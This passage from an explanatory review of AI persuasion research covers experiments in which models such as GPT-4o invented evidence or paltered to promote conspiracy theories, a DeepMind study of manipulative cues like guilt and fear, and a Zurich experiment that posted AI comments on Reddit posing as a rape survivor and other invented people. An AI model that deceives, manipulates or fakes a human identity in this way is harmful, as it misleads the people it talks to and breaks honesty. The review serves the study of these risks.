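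Other things could explain some of the remaining effect too. The model still made a false claim every conversation or two, and one vivid invention might be enough to persuade some people. Agreement may also have helped, since an AI that tells an unsure person their suspicions are reasonable might raise their confidence with hardly any facts. Participants in the truth-only experiment still found the promoting AI slightly more collaborative than the debunking one. That impression persisted while much of the persuasion disappeared, so it can't explain the whole effect of the models that could lie, but it might explain a good part of what remained.

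To tell these explanations apart, people would have to read the true claims and mark which ones suggest a false conclusion. This is much harder than marking false statements, as the low agreement between raters in the reasoning quiz showed.

### Whether the model could tell which claims were false

The truth-only instruction also helps show whether false statements were honest errors, which transcripts usually leave unclear. Most of GPT-4o's false claims disappeared when it was told to be accurate. If it had made them only because it had wrong information, the instruction should have done little to reduce them. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model's deception was at least partly "volitional", because it could avoid false claims when told to.

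This result doesn't necessarily mean that the model was lying the way the man with the faulty car was. Suppose someone tells the second seller, who knows nothing about his car's history, to say only what he can stand behind. He will stop claiming that the car has never had problems, although he never knew the claim was false. Likewise, GPT-4o may have switched to safer and better-known claims without having identified the others as false. The result rules out honest error as the main explanation, but leaves both lying and bullshit as possibilities.

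The models seem to have made false claims where their assigned position called for them. The ordinary model had the same permission to lie whether it was promoting or debunking a theory, but it made false claims about five times as often when promoting one. When debunking, the version without safeguards made false claims more often than the ordinary model (11.8% of its claims, compared with 4.5%) but was no more persuasive. This suggests that lying helped only when the model was arguing for a conspiracy theory and had fewer facts to use.

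### Models that refused

One of the four models in the last experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had nearly always agreed. So a developer can evidently train a model to refuse the task, without relying on anyone to add an instruction about the truth. A person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would be unlikely to add one. Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not as a defence against determined misuse.

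Models don't necessarily refuse more often as they improve. In February 2026, some of the same researchers tested newly released models on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade anyone, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request without tricks to get around its safeguards.

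Refusals also limit how far these results apply to AI in general. The findings on lying and paltering come from models that complied with the request, mainly GPT-4o. It is unknown how GPT-5.2 would argue for a conspiracy theory if someone got it to do so.

### An earlier test of permission to invent

Anthropic gave models permission to make things up before Costello and colleagues did. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, tested five versions of Claude. Each wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims about policy, such as that governments should regulate emotional AI companions. Readers rated their support for the claim on a seven-point scale before and after reading one argument.

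The models worked from four prompts. One asked for a compelling case, one for an expert mixture of logic, emotion and credibility, and one for logical reasoning. The fourth, called "Deceptive", let the models invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources, and was the most persuasive overall.

Anthropic's deceptive prompt may have been the most persuasive because none of its other prompts specifically asked for facts or statistics. That could explain why the result differs from the policy experiment, in which a model told to use fabricated information did no better than one told to use good facts. To test whether the evidence persuaded people because it was false, Anthropic would have needed a fifth prompt that asked for real statistics and sources. The truth-only experiment comes closer to such a test, because the model still had to supply strong, specific evidence and was only barred from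 inventing it.

Anthropic compared its models with people, asking three writers to argue for each claim and offering a bonus for the most persuasive writing. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the best model, was not statistically significant. The comparison provides little evidence about methods, because each model's score was an average over all four prompts, which mixed honest and deceptive arguments, while the people could write in any style and had no matching instruction about inventing facts. The models were also from an earlier generation, and they wrote each argument as a single text, without having to answer a sceptical reply.

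In the study, Claude 2 wrote arguments against facts that nobody seriously disputes, such as the freezing point of water, and readers' opinions hardly changed. This suggests a limit to how well false claims persuade. The conspiracy experiments, by contrast, involved people who had already said that they didn't know what to believe.

### Why lies might help more with conspiracy theories than with policy

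The simplest explanation for the different results is that some positions have more true evidence in their favour than others. Most policies have real advantages and drawbacks, so a model arguing for or against the two-child limit on benefits can find dozens of true facts that help, and inventing another adds little. The theory that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails has very little true evidence in its favour, so a promoter who can't invent any soon has to stretch a few odd facts. If this explanation is right, how much lying helps depends on how many good true facts support a position, whatever its subject.

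This would also help to explain Anthropic's result. The company chose issues that people had not yet discussed much, such as ethical rules for space exploration. There may have been few real statistics for a 2024 model to draw on, so invented ones would have been more useful than they are in an argument about pensions.

The debunking side usually has plenty of facts. David Rand, who worked on the conspiracy experiments, says in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that for classic theories "there's a lot of debunking information around". In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a debunking chatbot when fewer facts were available, in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The chatbot still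 reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events, even though the authorities knew little.

That result complicates the explanation but doesn't overturn it. A debunker can honestly say that nobody knows yet and ask what makes the other person so sure. The chatbot was instructed to do both. Uncertainty is enough to weaken a conspiracy theory, but a promoter has to give people a reason to believe that a particular secret plot took place, and so runs out of honest arguments sooner.

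Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An experiment could use positions on both policies and conspiracy theories, some with many true facts behind them and some with few, and randomly vary whether the model has permission to lie. If the supply of true facts is what matters, permission should help with any poorly supported position and make little difference to a well supported one.

### How people promote conspiracy theories

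These experiments had no human persuaders, so any comparison with people has to rely on other research. The models' methods best match people's in the use of real facts that look odd out of context. Costello and colleagues note that using accurate information deceptively is common in human conspiracy theorising, and people were making the argument about jet fuel and steel long before chatbots existed. That argument would have appeared many times in the human writing used to train a model. The model may be repeating people's misleading uses of true facts as often as it composes its own.

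The truth-only test has a human parallel. Some of the buyers whom Rogers and colleagues told not to lie paltered instead. So both people and a model sometimes palter when someone rules out lying but leaves the incentive to mislead. The sizes of the two results aren't comparable, because one counts people who paltered and the other measures how far beliefs moved.

The experiments can't show whether people would invent evidence as often as GPT-4o did, choose their sources as selectively, or lose as much persuasive power if they had to be truthful. People might lose less if they rely more on personal stories and on the listener knowing them, but they might lose more because few people can recall a dozen accurate and suggestive facts about the Kennedy assassination on demand. To find out, researchers would have to give human persuaders the same targets and the same two sets of instructions.

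Such persuaders would also differ from most people who spread conspiracy theories in everyday life. Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe many believers as reasonable but misinformed. A man who tells a relative that jet fuel can't melt steel probably believes that something else brought down the Twin Towers, and may never have heard that steel weakens long before it melts. GPT-4o could make the same argument to one person and then, if instructed to argue the opposite, explain to the next person why the argument fails.

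## Looking for human manipulation tactics in AI conversations

The policy and conspiracy experiments mostly checked whether persuaders' claims were true. But people can also manipulate each other with true claims, like the car seller who mentions his unpaid day off. To detect this kind of influence, researchers usually draw up a list of known tactics and look for them in transcripts.

### Eight cues

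Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for eight *manipulative cues*, tactics that a judge can mark as present or absent in a text. The table gives a made-up example of each, from someone arguing that the police should use live facial recognition, one of the policies in the study.

| Cue | What the persuader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel that they are acting wrongly | "If you oppose this, you're letting the victims down." |
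| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates or invents a danger | "Without it, nobody will be safe on a train again." |
| Othering and maligning | Gives an outside group bad traits or blames it unfairly | "Only people with something to hide object." |
| Doubt in environment | Undermines trust in the people and institutions around the person | "You can't believe what the news says about wrongful arrests." |
| Doubt in perception | Makes the person distrust their own memory or judgement | "You're remembering that wrongly. You told me you felt unsafe." |
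| False promise | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to come | "Support this and your street will be free of crime by spring." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushes the person to fit in with others | "Do you want to be the only one on your road who's against it?" |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a time limit or a shortage | "Decide today, or the chance will be gone." |

The cues come from a longer list that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) compiled from research in psychology, political science and other fields in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Most of the eight cues belong to one of the list's six groups, called "manipulative strategies". The other groups include flattery, fake expertise and cherry-picking of facts. Akbulut and colleagues consulted outside experts and kept the cues they thought most threatened people's ability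 to decide for themselves. As a result, a model could invent a reassuring statistic or leave out an awkward fact without showing any of the eight cues.

### Conversations about policies, funds and supplements

The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and each did one of three tasks. In the policy task, people rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that worked fast but left people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

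The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. Some talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues. Others talked to the same model when it was given only a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The rest turned over cards with short written arguments for one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

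This design separately measures *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, and *efficacy*, which is how much its conversations change what people believe or do. A model with high propensity might use guilt in every message without convincing anyone.

### How often the model used the cues

A language model labelled every response in the policy conversations. It found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of responses when the model writing them had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model had only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

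The researchers tested the judge on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, and it was right about 95% of the time. They then collected harder examples, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked ordinary people to label them. The judge agreed with those labels only 57% of the time.

Experts also labelled a small sample of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which, like the kappa in the reasoning quiz, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It can also fall below 0. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and slightly below zero between the experts and ordinary people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the judge came closer to expert opinion than the public did, but 0.15 is still very low.

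The disagreement is understandable, because to label an appeal to fear, a judge has to know how large the real danger is and decide how much exaggeration is too much. The cards against facial recognition included a fair warning that the technology had led to the arrest of innocent people. Telling someone that the cameras will put them in jail would be fearmongering, and many possible warnings fall between the two.

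The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the exact rates are uncertain. False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 8.8%. The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which a second model played the participant. When the first model's only task was to help this participant reach a decision, the judge found cues in 1.9% of responses. That figure should have been higher if the judge often mislabeled ordinary advice as manipulation. The judge might still make more mistakes with one-sided arguments than with balanced advice.

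### More cues without more persuasion

The next table shows the share of people who changed their minds or acted, calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the view the model or the cards promoted.

| | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
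| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated part of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial of the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In the policy conversations, the model used cues more than three times as often when it was instructed to manipulate, but it wasn't significantly more persuasive on any measure. A difference of three or four percentage points in how many people changed sides could easily be chance. But each group had only about 500 people who had started out opposed, so by a rough calculation, a real advantage of up to about ten points is still possible.

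The instruction to manipulate did matter in some other conversations. Across the three tasks, the version of the model with this instruction did significantly better than the version with only a goal in three of 12 comparisons. All three differences concerned beliefs, and two came from the health task. In the health task, the model with only a goal was no better than the cards at changing people's minds, and worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held.

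The results don't establish that manipulation works better for supplements than for policies, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. Nobody knows whether the model used more of them in the health task. Participants' ratings suggest another explanation for the results. On a five-point scale, they rated the health model's knowledge at 2.78 when it had only a goal and 3.32 when it had instructions to manipulate. They also rated it as more helpful with those instructions. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards made the model repetitive and unengaging on health. The instruction to manipulate may have loosened these safeguards and so given people a better conversation.

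The health cards, which resembled reviews from people who had tried the supplements, were unusually persuasive, so the AI looked weaker by comparison in that task. The results also varied by country. Indian participants were more likely than the others to act on what they had heard about policies and supplements, for example by signing a petition or paying for a trial, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

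### Which cues went with success

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their minds or act when a policy conversation contained a particular cue. Othering and doubt in environment were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour.

As with flattery in the reasoning quiz, these correlations don't show what caused what. A model may turn to guilt because the person has already rejected its other arguments, and doubt about the news may come up mostly with people who already distrust it. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and chance alone would make one or two of them look significant. The researchers didn't correct for this, and they present the analysis as exploratory.

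If the correlations reflect cause and effect, they would help explain why more cues didn't mean more persuasion. Fear and guilt were among the cues the model used most, and they may have made some people harder to persuade while its attacks on outsiders persuaded others. People may also have noticed the pressure. In the policy task, they rated the model told to manipulate as slightly less balanced than the model given only a goal (3.50 versus 3.70 out of 5) and slightly less concerned with helping them make the best decision.

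A simpler explanation is that the cues were a small part of the conversation. Even the model told to manipulate used none of them in about 70% of its responses, where it presumably made much the same arguments as the other version. People could also ask either version questions and get answers, which they couldn't do with the cards. If ordinary argument accounted for most of the persuasion, a few appeals to guilt would have added little.

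### A list of deceptive strategies from AI writing

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, started with 840 arguments that five versions of Claude wrote for Anthropic's study of persuasion, where the models were allowed to make things up. They then gave the same task to five models each from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, bringing the total to 3,360 arguments.

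Two people and three language models then read each argument, named its main deceptive tactic and quoted the evidence. No model read arguments written by models from its own family, because it might have treated patterns in its own writing as normal. Experts merged similar labels, leaving 79 candidate strategies.

The experts filtered these using two theories about human communication. One was the classical division of rhetoric into appeals to logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility. The other was *Information Manipulation Theory*, which describes how people deceive by saying false things, concealing relevant ones or being ambiguous. A strategy had to fit both theories to stay on the list. Further merging reduced the list to eight:

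| Strategy | What the persuader does |
|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or presents only the helpful part of real data |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps a claim vague and leaves others to disprove it |
| Authority misuse | Invents credentials or quotes experts out of context |
| Topic manipulation | Changes the subject, distorts the opposing view or attacks the people who hold it |
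| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses feelings such as pity or hope to discourage careful thought |
| Appeal to social norms | Treats a view as right because most people hold it |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors to steer how people see the issue |

This list overlaps with DeepMind's on emotion and social pressure, but it covers invented evidence much better. It also puts lying and paltering into one category, information manipulation, which includes both made-up facts and a slanted choice of real ones. So a result for that strategy can't show which of the two persuaded people.

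The boundaries between the strategies may also be less clear than they appear in the table. When two experts reviewed the labels, alpha was 0.76, much higher than in DeepMind's hard cases. But they counted different labels as agreement if they decided after discussion that the labels meant the same thing, which makes agreement easier to reach. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people outside the project could tell the strategies apart.

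### Testing the strategies on readers

To find out which strategies worked, the researchers recruited 634 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups. They analysed the answers of the 602 who passed attention checks, about 60 per group. Eight groups read arguments that each used one strategy, a ninth read arguments that combined three, and a control group read arguments based only on facts. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, wrote all 200 arguments, including the factual ones.

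Each participant read one argument on each of ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and a ban on selling petrol cars. The researchers picked topics on which many people in Anthropic's study were neutral, because firm opinions hardly change. Half of the arguments supported the reader's existing view and half opposed it. Readers rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after each argument, and the researchers counted any movement in the intended direction as a success. A drop from 6 to 5 could count, even though the reader still agreed with the original claim.

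Information manipulation succeeded in 69.7% of cases where it opposed the reader's view, and uncertainty exploitation in 57.3%. Only these two strategies moved opposed readers significantly further than the factual arguments did. Authority misuse and topic manipulation each succeeded about 39% of the time.

Arguments that supported what readers already thought succeeded much less often, at 35.2% for information manipulation and 28.2% for uncertainty exploitation. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because someone who starts at 6 can move up by only one point but down by five. People who give an extreme answer also tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. These effects don't undermine the comparison with the factual arguments, because readers of those had the same scale.

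The combined arguments did no better than the strongest single strategy. Yeo and colleagues suggest that one strong tactic may already achieve most of the persuasion that is possible, or that several together may make readers suspicious. The length limit could also explain the result. Every argument had about 250 to 300 words, so a combined argument that also had to stir emotions and use loaded language had less space for invented evidence.

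People who knew little about a topic shifted their views more in response to opposing arguments, especially those that used uncertainty exploitation or information manipulation. So did people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. How much people trusted AI made no significant difference.

### A convincing story with doubtful numbers

In a smaller follow-up, ten people thought aloud as they read arguments that used the two strongest strategies. Several changed their minds even though they didn't believe the details. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but found the argument plausible once they ignored the number. Another, who strongly opposed the petrol-car ban, read the made-up claim that switching to electric vehicles would cut toxic pollutants by over 90%. They doubted the figure but moved to a neutral position because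 the general idea seemed reasonable.

Uncertainty exploitation often worked by shifting the argument to claims about the distant future, which nobody could check. A participant who had worried about drones with hidden cameras became more supportive of regulation after reading about collisions with aircraft. Another said such arguments gain force "because no one knows the future".

The main experiment suggests that false numbers help persuade even readers who ignore them and accept only the story around them. In that experiment, information manipulation was more persuasive than factual arguments on the same topics. A number may make a story seem well supported even to readers who think the number is too high. They might conclude that the true reduction in pollutants is 50% instead of 90% and still regard the matter as settled. An invented case can also be tidier than a real one, since real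 evidence on electric cars comes with exceptions.

These explanations are guesses, because ten interviews are too few to establish how most readers think. Each strategy also had only one text for each side of each topic, and the information-manipulation texts may have been better written than the others. Claude also wrote the control arguments, so some of their factual claims may have been wrong.

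Still, the interviews suggest that fact-checks may not be enough to protect people, because a reader who learns that the 90% figure is invented may keep the belief anyway. Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments, but there a model rebutted the whole argument, not just one figure.

### Copying a tactic and choosing it

DeepMind's model showed that it could imitate human manipulators when it followed an instruction to use guilt and fear. This isn't surprising, since it was trained on human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) explains that the instruction was meant to simulate misuse and cautions that behaviour in a controlled test doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The 30.3% is therefore most relevant to what a dishonest user could get from the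 model.

The reading experiment by Yeo and colleagues has the same limit, because the researchers told Claude which strategy to use in each argument. The 840 arguments from Anthropic's study give slightly better evidence of what models prefer. The Claude models that wrote them were allowed to deceive and could choose how, and the researchers found that emotional manipulation, information manipulation and manipulative framing appeared together most often. Emotional manipulation and framing did not move opposed readers significantly further than the facts did, so the models' common choices weren't always the most effective.

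The 8.8% rate for the model given only a persuasive goal is better evidence of a tendency, since nobody asked that model for manipulative cues. The pattern is clearer in DeepMind's simulated conversations, where the judge found cues in 1.9% of responses when the model was helping someone decide, 22.3% when it had a persuasive goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The simulated participants seem to have provoked more cues than real people did, so these rates aren't realistic. But a persuasive goal was apparently enough to make the model use tactics it rarely used when helping.

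Even this doesn't show that the model used guilt because it expected guilt to work. Political writing is full of blame and warnings, so a model asked for a persuasive political message may simply reproduce them. Lin and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why models made more false claims when supporting right-wing candidates. A person who copies the tone of campaign leaflets uses the same tactic as a deliberate manipulator, but for a different purpose.

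It is also unclear whether 8.8% is high or low, because neither study included human persuaders. DeepMind compared its model with cards, and Yeo and colleagues compared deceptive AI arguments with factual ones. A human volunteer defending a policy by text might use one of the eight cues in 2% of messages or in 40%.

### What a list of human tactics can't find

The lists also limit what these studies could show about how people and AI differ. El-Sayed and colleagues kept only mechanisms that existing research clearly links to persuasion, and most of the evidence on manipulative strategies comes from psychologists who studied how people influence each other. They had to change peer pressure, for example, to "social conformity pressure" because an AI system can't belong to anyone's group of friends. They describe the result as a starting point and not a complete list.

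A judge given a list of human manipulation tactics can report that a model used some of them or none, but not that it used a tactic people don't use. If researchers look only for human methods, any tactics they find will make AI seem human.

Yeo and colleagues recognised this danger, so they began with AI writing. They then removed any candidate strategy that didn't fit two theories about human communication. Those theories are broad, so the filter may have removed nothing important, but it would have removed a new method of influence that involved no false, hidden or ambiguous information.

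DeepMind's results suggest that its list of cues leaves out something important. The policy model that was given only a goal used none of the eight cues in more than 91% of its responses, yet 46% of opposed participants changed sides, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. Much of this extra persuasion may have been legitimate, because the model could answer questions. Some of it may have come from cherry-picked or invented facts, or from the number of claims the model made, as in the political conversations. The cue counts can't distinguish good explanation from these other methods.

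Some methods may not be visible in a single response. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that an AI system with a long memory could influence someone over many conversations, in steps too small to notice. Suppose a chatbot gradually leads a user to distrust her doctor. On Monday it mentions that doctors are busy, and a week later that a second opinion never hurts. A month later, it reminds her that her last prescription didn't help. A judge that labels each response separately might mark all three as harmless, and so might the user. A person with a good memory and a lot of patience could do the same to a friend, but could hardly do it to thousands of people at once.

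## False identities on a Reddit debating forum

A persuader can also deceive people about who is speaking. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum. Unlike the participants in the earlier experiments, the forum's members had not agreed to take part in a study, and they believed they were arguing with other people. Many of the comments included invented details about the supposed writer's life.

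The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion, for example that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a *delta* (Δ). The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In March 2025, the researchers told the moderators what they had done, and the moderators told the members on 26 April, in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025).

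### How the comments were written and posted

The researchers described their method in a short unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which leaves out their names. First, a model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply:

- For *generic* replies, the models saw only the post.
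- For *personalised* replies, they also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- *Community-aligned* replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the first two kinds. For every post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the winner through a knockout tournament. The winning reply appeared after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours, presumably because an instant reply would have looked suspicious.

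A researcher also reviewed each comment. The social scientist Kevin Munger quotes the plan for this review in *do not worry about ethical implications*. Under the plan, the team would delete comments that were ethically problematic or that mentioned being written by AI. The review therefore helped to hide the use of AI as well as to prevent harm.

The researchers report that no forum user said they suspected AI had written the comments, whereas nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 in the reasoning quiz recognised it as an AI. But the quiz asked people to guess, and forum users may have kept their doubts to themselves. When the moderators disclosed the experiment, they had to reassure members that one of the forum's rules did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit itself did better than its users, removing 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re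 being persuaded by a person*.

### The people the AI claimed to be

One account claimed to be a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. The CMV Mod Team also lists accounts posing as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

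Some of the inventions were elaborate. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a comment in which the AI invented a narrator with a Hispanic wife and in-laws. The story went that her parents had come from El Salvador and her father had received an amnesty in 1993. Her family had never voted Republican, but all of them except two aunts wanted tight immigration control.

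*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) measured how common such claims were by having a language model label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 42.9% of them, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnic background or being a survivor. In 64.7%, the writer appealed to personal experience. The second figure can be higher because a writer can describe an experience, such as meeting construction workers, without claiming an identity. Only 3.9% of the comments claimed formal credentials.

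Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they don't give an error rate. Where the labels are right, the identity claims are false, because a language model has no job, family or past. The AI hotel reviews were false for the same reason.

People on the forum also argue from experience, but apparently less often than the AI did. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier studies in which most human counterarguments appealed to no authority, not even the writer's own experience. When people did appeal to authority, they used experience more often than outside sources. The AI comments used both heavily, with outside sources in 74.8% of them. But the human figures come from other samples of comments, and nobody has yet compared the AI comments with human replies to the same posts. The AI comments were also long, with a median of 226 words, which leaves more room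 for both an outside source and a personal experience.

### Counting deltas

The researchers measured success by the share of comments that earned a delta:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

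They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than about 99% of those users.

The figure for people covers only direct replies to the original post, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster's view. A reply counted as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion that followed it, so the scoring was fairly generous to people. The researchers also checked that the AI's lead didn't come from replying quickly.

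A bigger problem is that the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061 the AI had commented on. Munger argues that the missing posts could explain the whole result if the AI was more persuasive on the posts that survived. A rough calculation suggests that they probably don't. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI earned about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. Even if it had earned none on the 583 missing posts, its success rate would have been 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. But the AI's true lead could be much smaller than the reported one.

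The comparison was also uneven. The AI wrote 16 replies to each post and published the best one, which few people would do, and many of the human comments were probably written quickly. The AI answered only posts that it could discuss without recent knowledge, and it is unclear from the draft whether the human figure is limited to the same kind of post. Some of the "human" commenters may have used AI too, as *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (The Atlantic, 2025) notes.

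Deltas are also hard to interpret. Unlike the ratings in the political experiments, a delta doesn't show how much someone's view changed or how long the change lasted. In a discussion about teachers' pay that the researchers reproduce, the poster awarded a delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, which may reflect a small change of mind or a large one.

These questions will probably remain open, because the researchers decided not to publish after Reddit threatened legal action. They also apologised and permanently stopped using the data, Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. According to a statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants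 as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the project's insights too important to suppress.

### Why checking the arguments would miss the lie

Fact-checkers in the political experiments scored claims that someone could look up. They couldn't check whether an anonymous Reddit user has a Hispanic wife, but they could check the comment's broader point, that some immigrant families who don't vote Republican want strict immigration control. That point is very likely true, so the comment might get a high accuracy score even though all the evidence it offers is invented.

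The identity matters because readers treat it as a reason to believe the argument. Someone who has worked in a shelter has seen things most people haven't. A Black man who criticises Black Lives Matter gives readers some reason to think the criticism doesn't come from racial prejudice. It is also awkward to tell a rape survivor that he is wrong about how survivors feel. Like the car buyer, a reader can reason carefully and still be misled because the premise is false. Readers may also come away with a false idea of what abuse survivors or Black men think, even if their view on the original question doesn't change.

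People have long done the same thing. A witness who falsely claims to have seen an accident offers the court evidence that doesn't exist, even if the accident happened as he describes. But the court knows his name, and a lawyer can ask where he was standing. Readers of an anonymous forum can also ask questions, but they have little to check the answers against.

The closest human equivalent is a *sock puppet*, an online account that someone runs while pretending to be another person. For example, a novelist might praise her own book while posing as a reader. The Zurich accounts used the same basic tactic. People often run several sock puppets at once to make a view look popular, but the Zurich accounts could hardly have done this, because the 1,532 released AI comments were spread over 1,515 discussions and the accounts rarely appeared together. A model can also invent a new false identity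 for every comment, whereas a person has to think up each one. For the personalised replies, the model could also choose an identity to suit the reader's age, ethnicity and politics.

### Who chose the deception

The researchers decided to hide that AI was writing the comments. They argued that this was necessary because real bad actors wouldn't identify themselves either. They also planned to let the models pose as invented people. A prompt that Willison quotes from a planning document ruled out "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

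This is an odd distinction, since an invented writer's claim to have been raped at 15 is also a claim about a real event. But it makes the division of responsibility fairly clear, assuming the researchers used the prompt as planned. They allowed the model to invent a person, and the model chose whether to do so and whom to invent. The quoted instructions didn't tell it to pose as a rape survivor. A second model then picked that comment over 15 others, and a researcher read it and left it up.

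The high rate of personal claims is therefore weak evidence of what the models would do on their own. The judge may have favoured personal stories, which would make them more common in the published comments than in the drafts. The community-aligned model had also learned from successful human comments, and some of these presumably described the writers' real experiences, which become false claims when a model imitates them.

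Munger calls the comments bullshit rather than lies because, in his view, a model's text means nothing until someone presents it as a person's words. This fits the invented family quite well, since a model allowed to make up a persona might write the same paragraph for a novel, where it would deceive nobody. But the prompt also asked the model to change its partner's opinion, so it was more than a request for fiction. Whether or not the model lied, the researchers clearly meant readers to believe that a person was speaking.

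In the prompt for guessing posters' characteristics, the researchers also falsely told a model that the posters had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Jaidka and Ahmed write that the researchers told at least some of the AI persuaders to disregard ethical implications. However, the wording that 404 Media published comes from the profiling prompt, and the planned writing prompt at least forbade lies about facts, so the comments probably don't show how models argue when nobody sets any limits.

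### Whether the false identities caused the success

The experiment can't show whether the invented identities made the comments more persuasive, because the researchers didn't randomly vary whether a model could use them. As Willison points out, the results might only mean that debaters who can make up personal stories, whether people or machines, do better than those who stick to the truth. Some human commenters may have been lying about themselves too, but most probably weren't.

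The researchers did vary whether the model had information about the reader, and this made little difference. Personalised replies beat generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, or about two deltas if each group had around 160 posts. Information about the target also added very little in the political experiments. But pretending to be someone else is a separate tactic, and it might work without any information about the reader.

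The community-aligned replies did only about half as well as the others. The released comments aren't labelled by condition, so we can't tell from them whether these replies contained fewer invented identities.

False identities could plausibly help an AI persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that stories may work less well when they come from an AI, because people find AI less empathic. Readers who think a person wrote the story have no such reason to discount it. But more than half of the AI comments claimed no identity, and about three quarters cited outside sources, so much of their success could have come from ordinary arguments selected from 16 drafts.

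A fairer test would recruit people who had agreed that a study might temporarily deceive them. They would read the same argument with or without an invented life story, and human persuaders would also be allowed to invent one. The researchers could then reveal that the survivor or shelter worker never existed and ask people again what they believed. Those who returned to their old view had probably relied on the identity, while those who kept the new one may have been convinced by the argument itself. The forum's members learned in April 2025 that AI had written the comments, but none of the published accounts seems to record how many people who had awarded deltas then returned to their original view.

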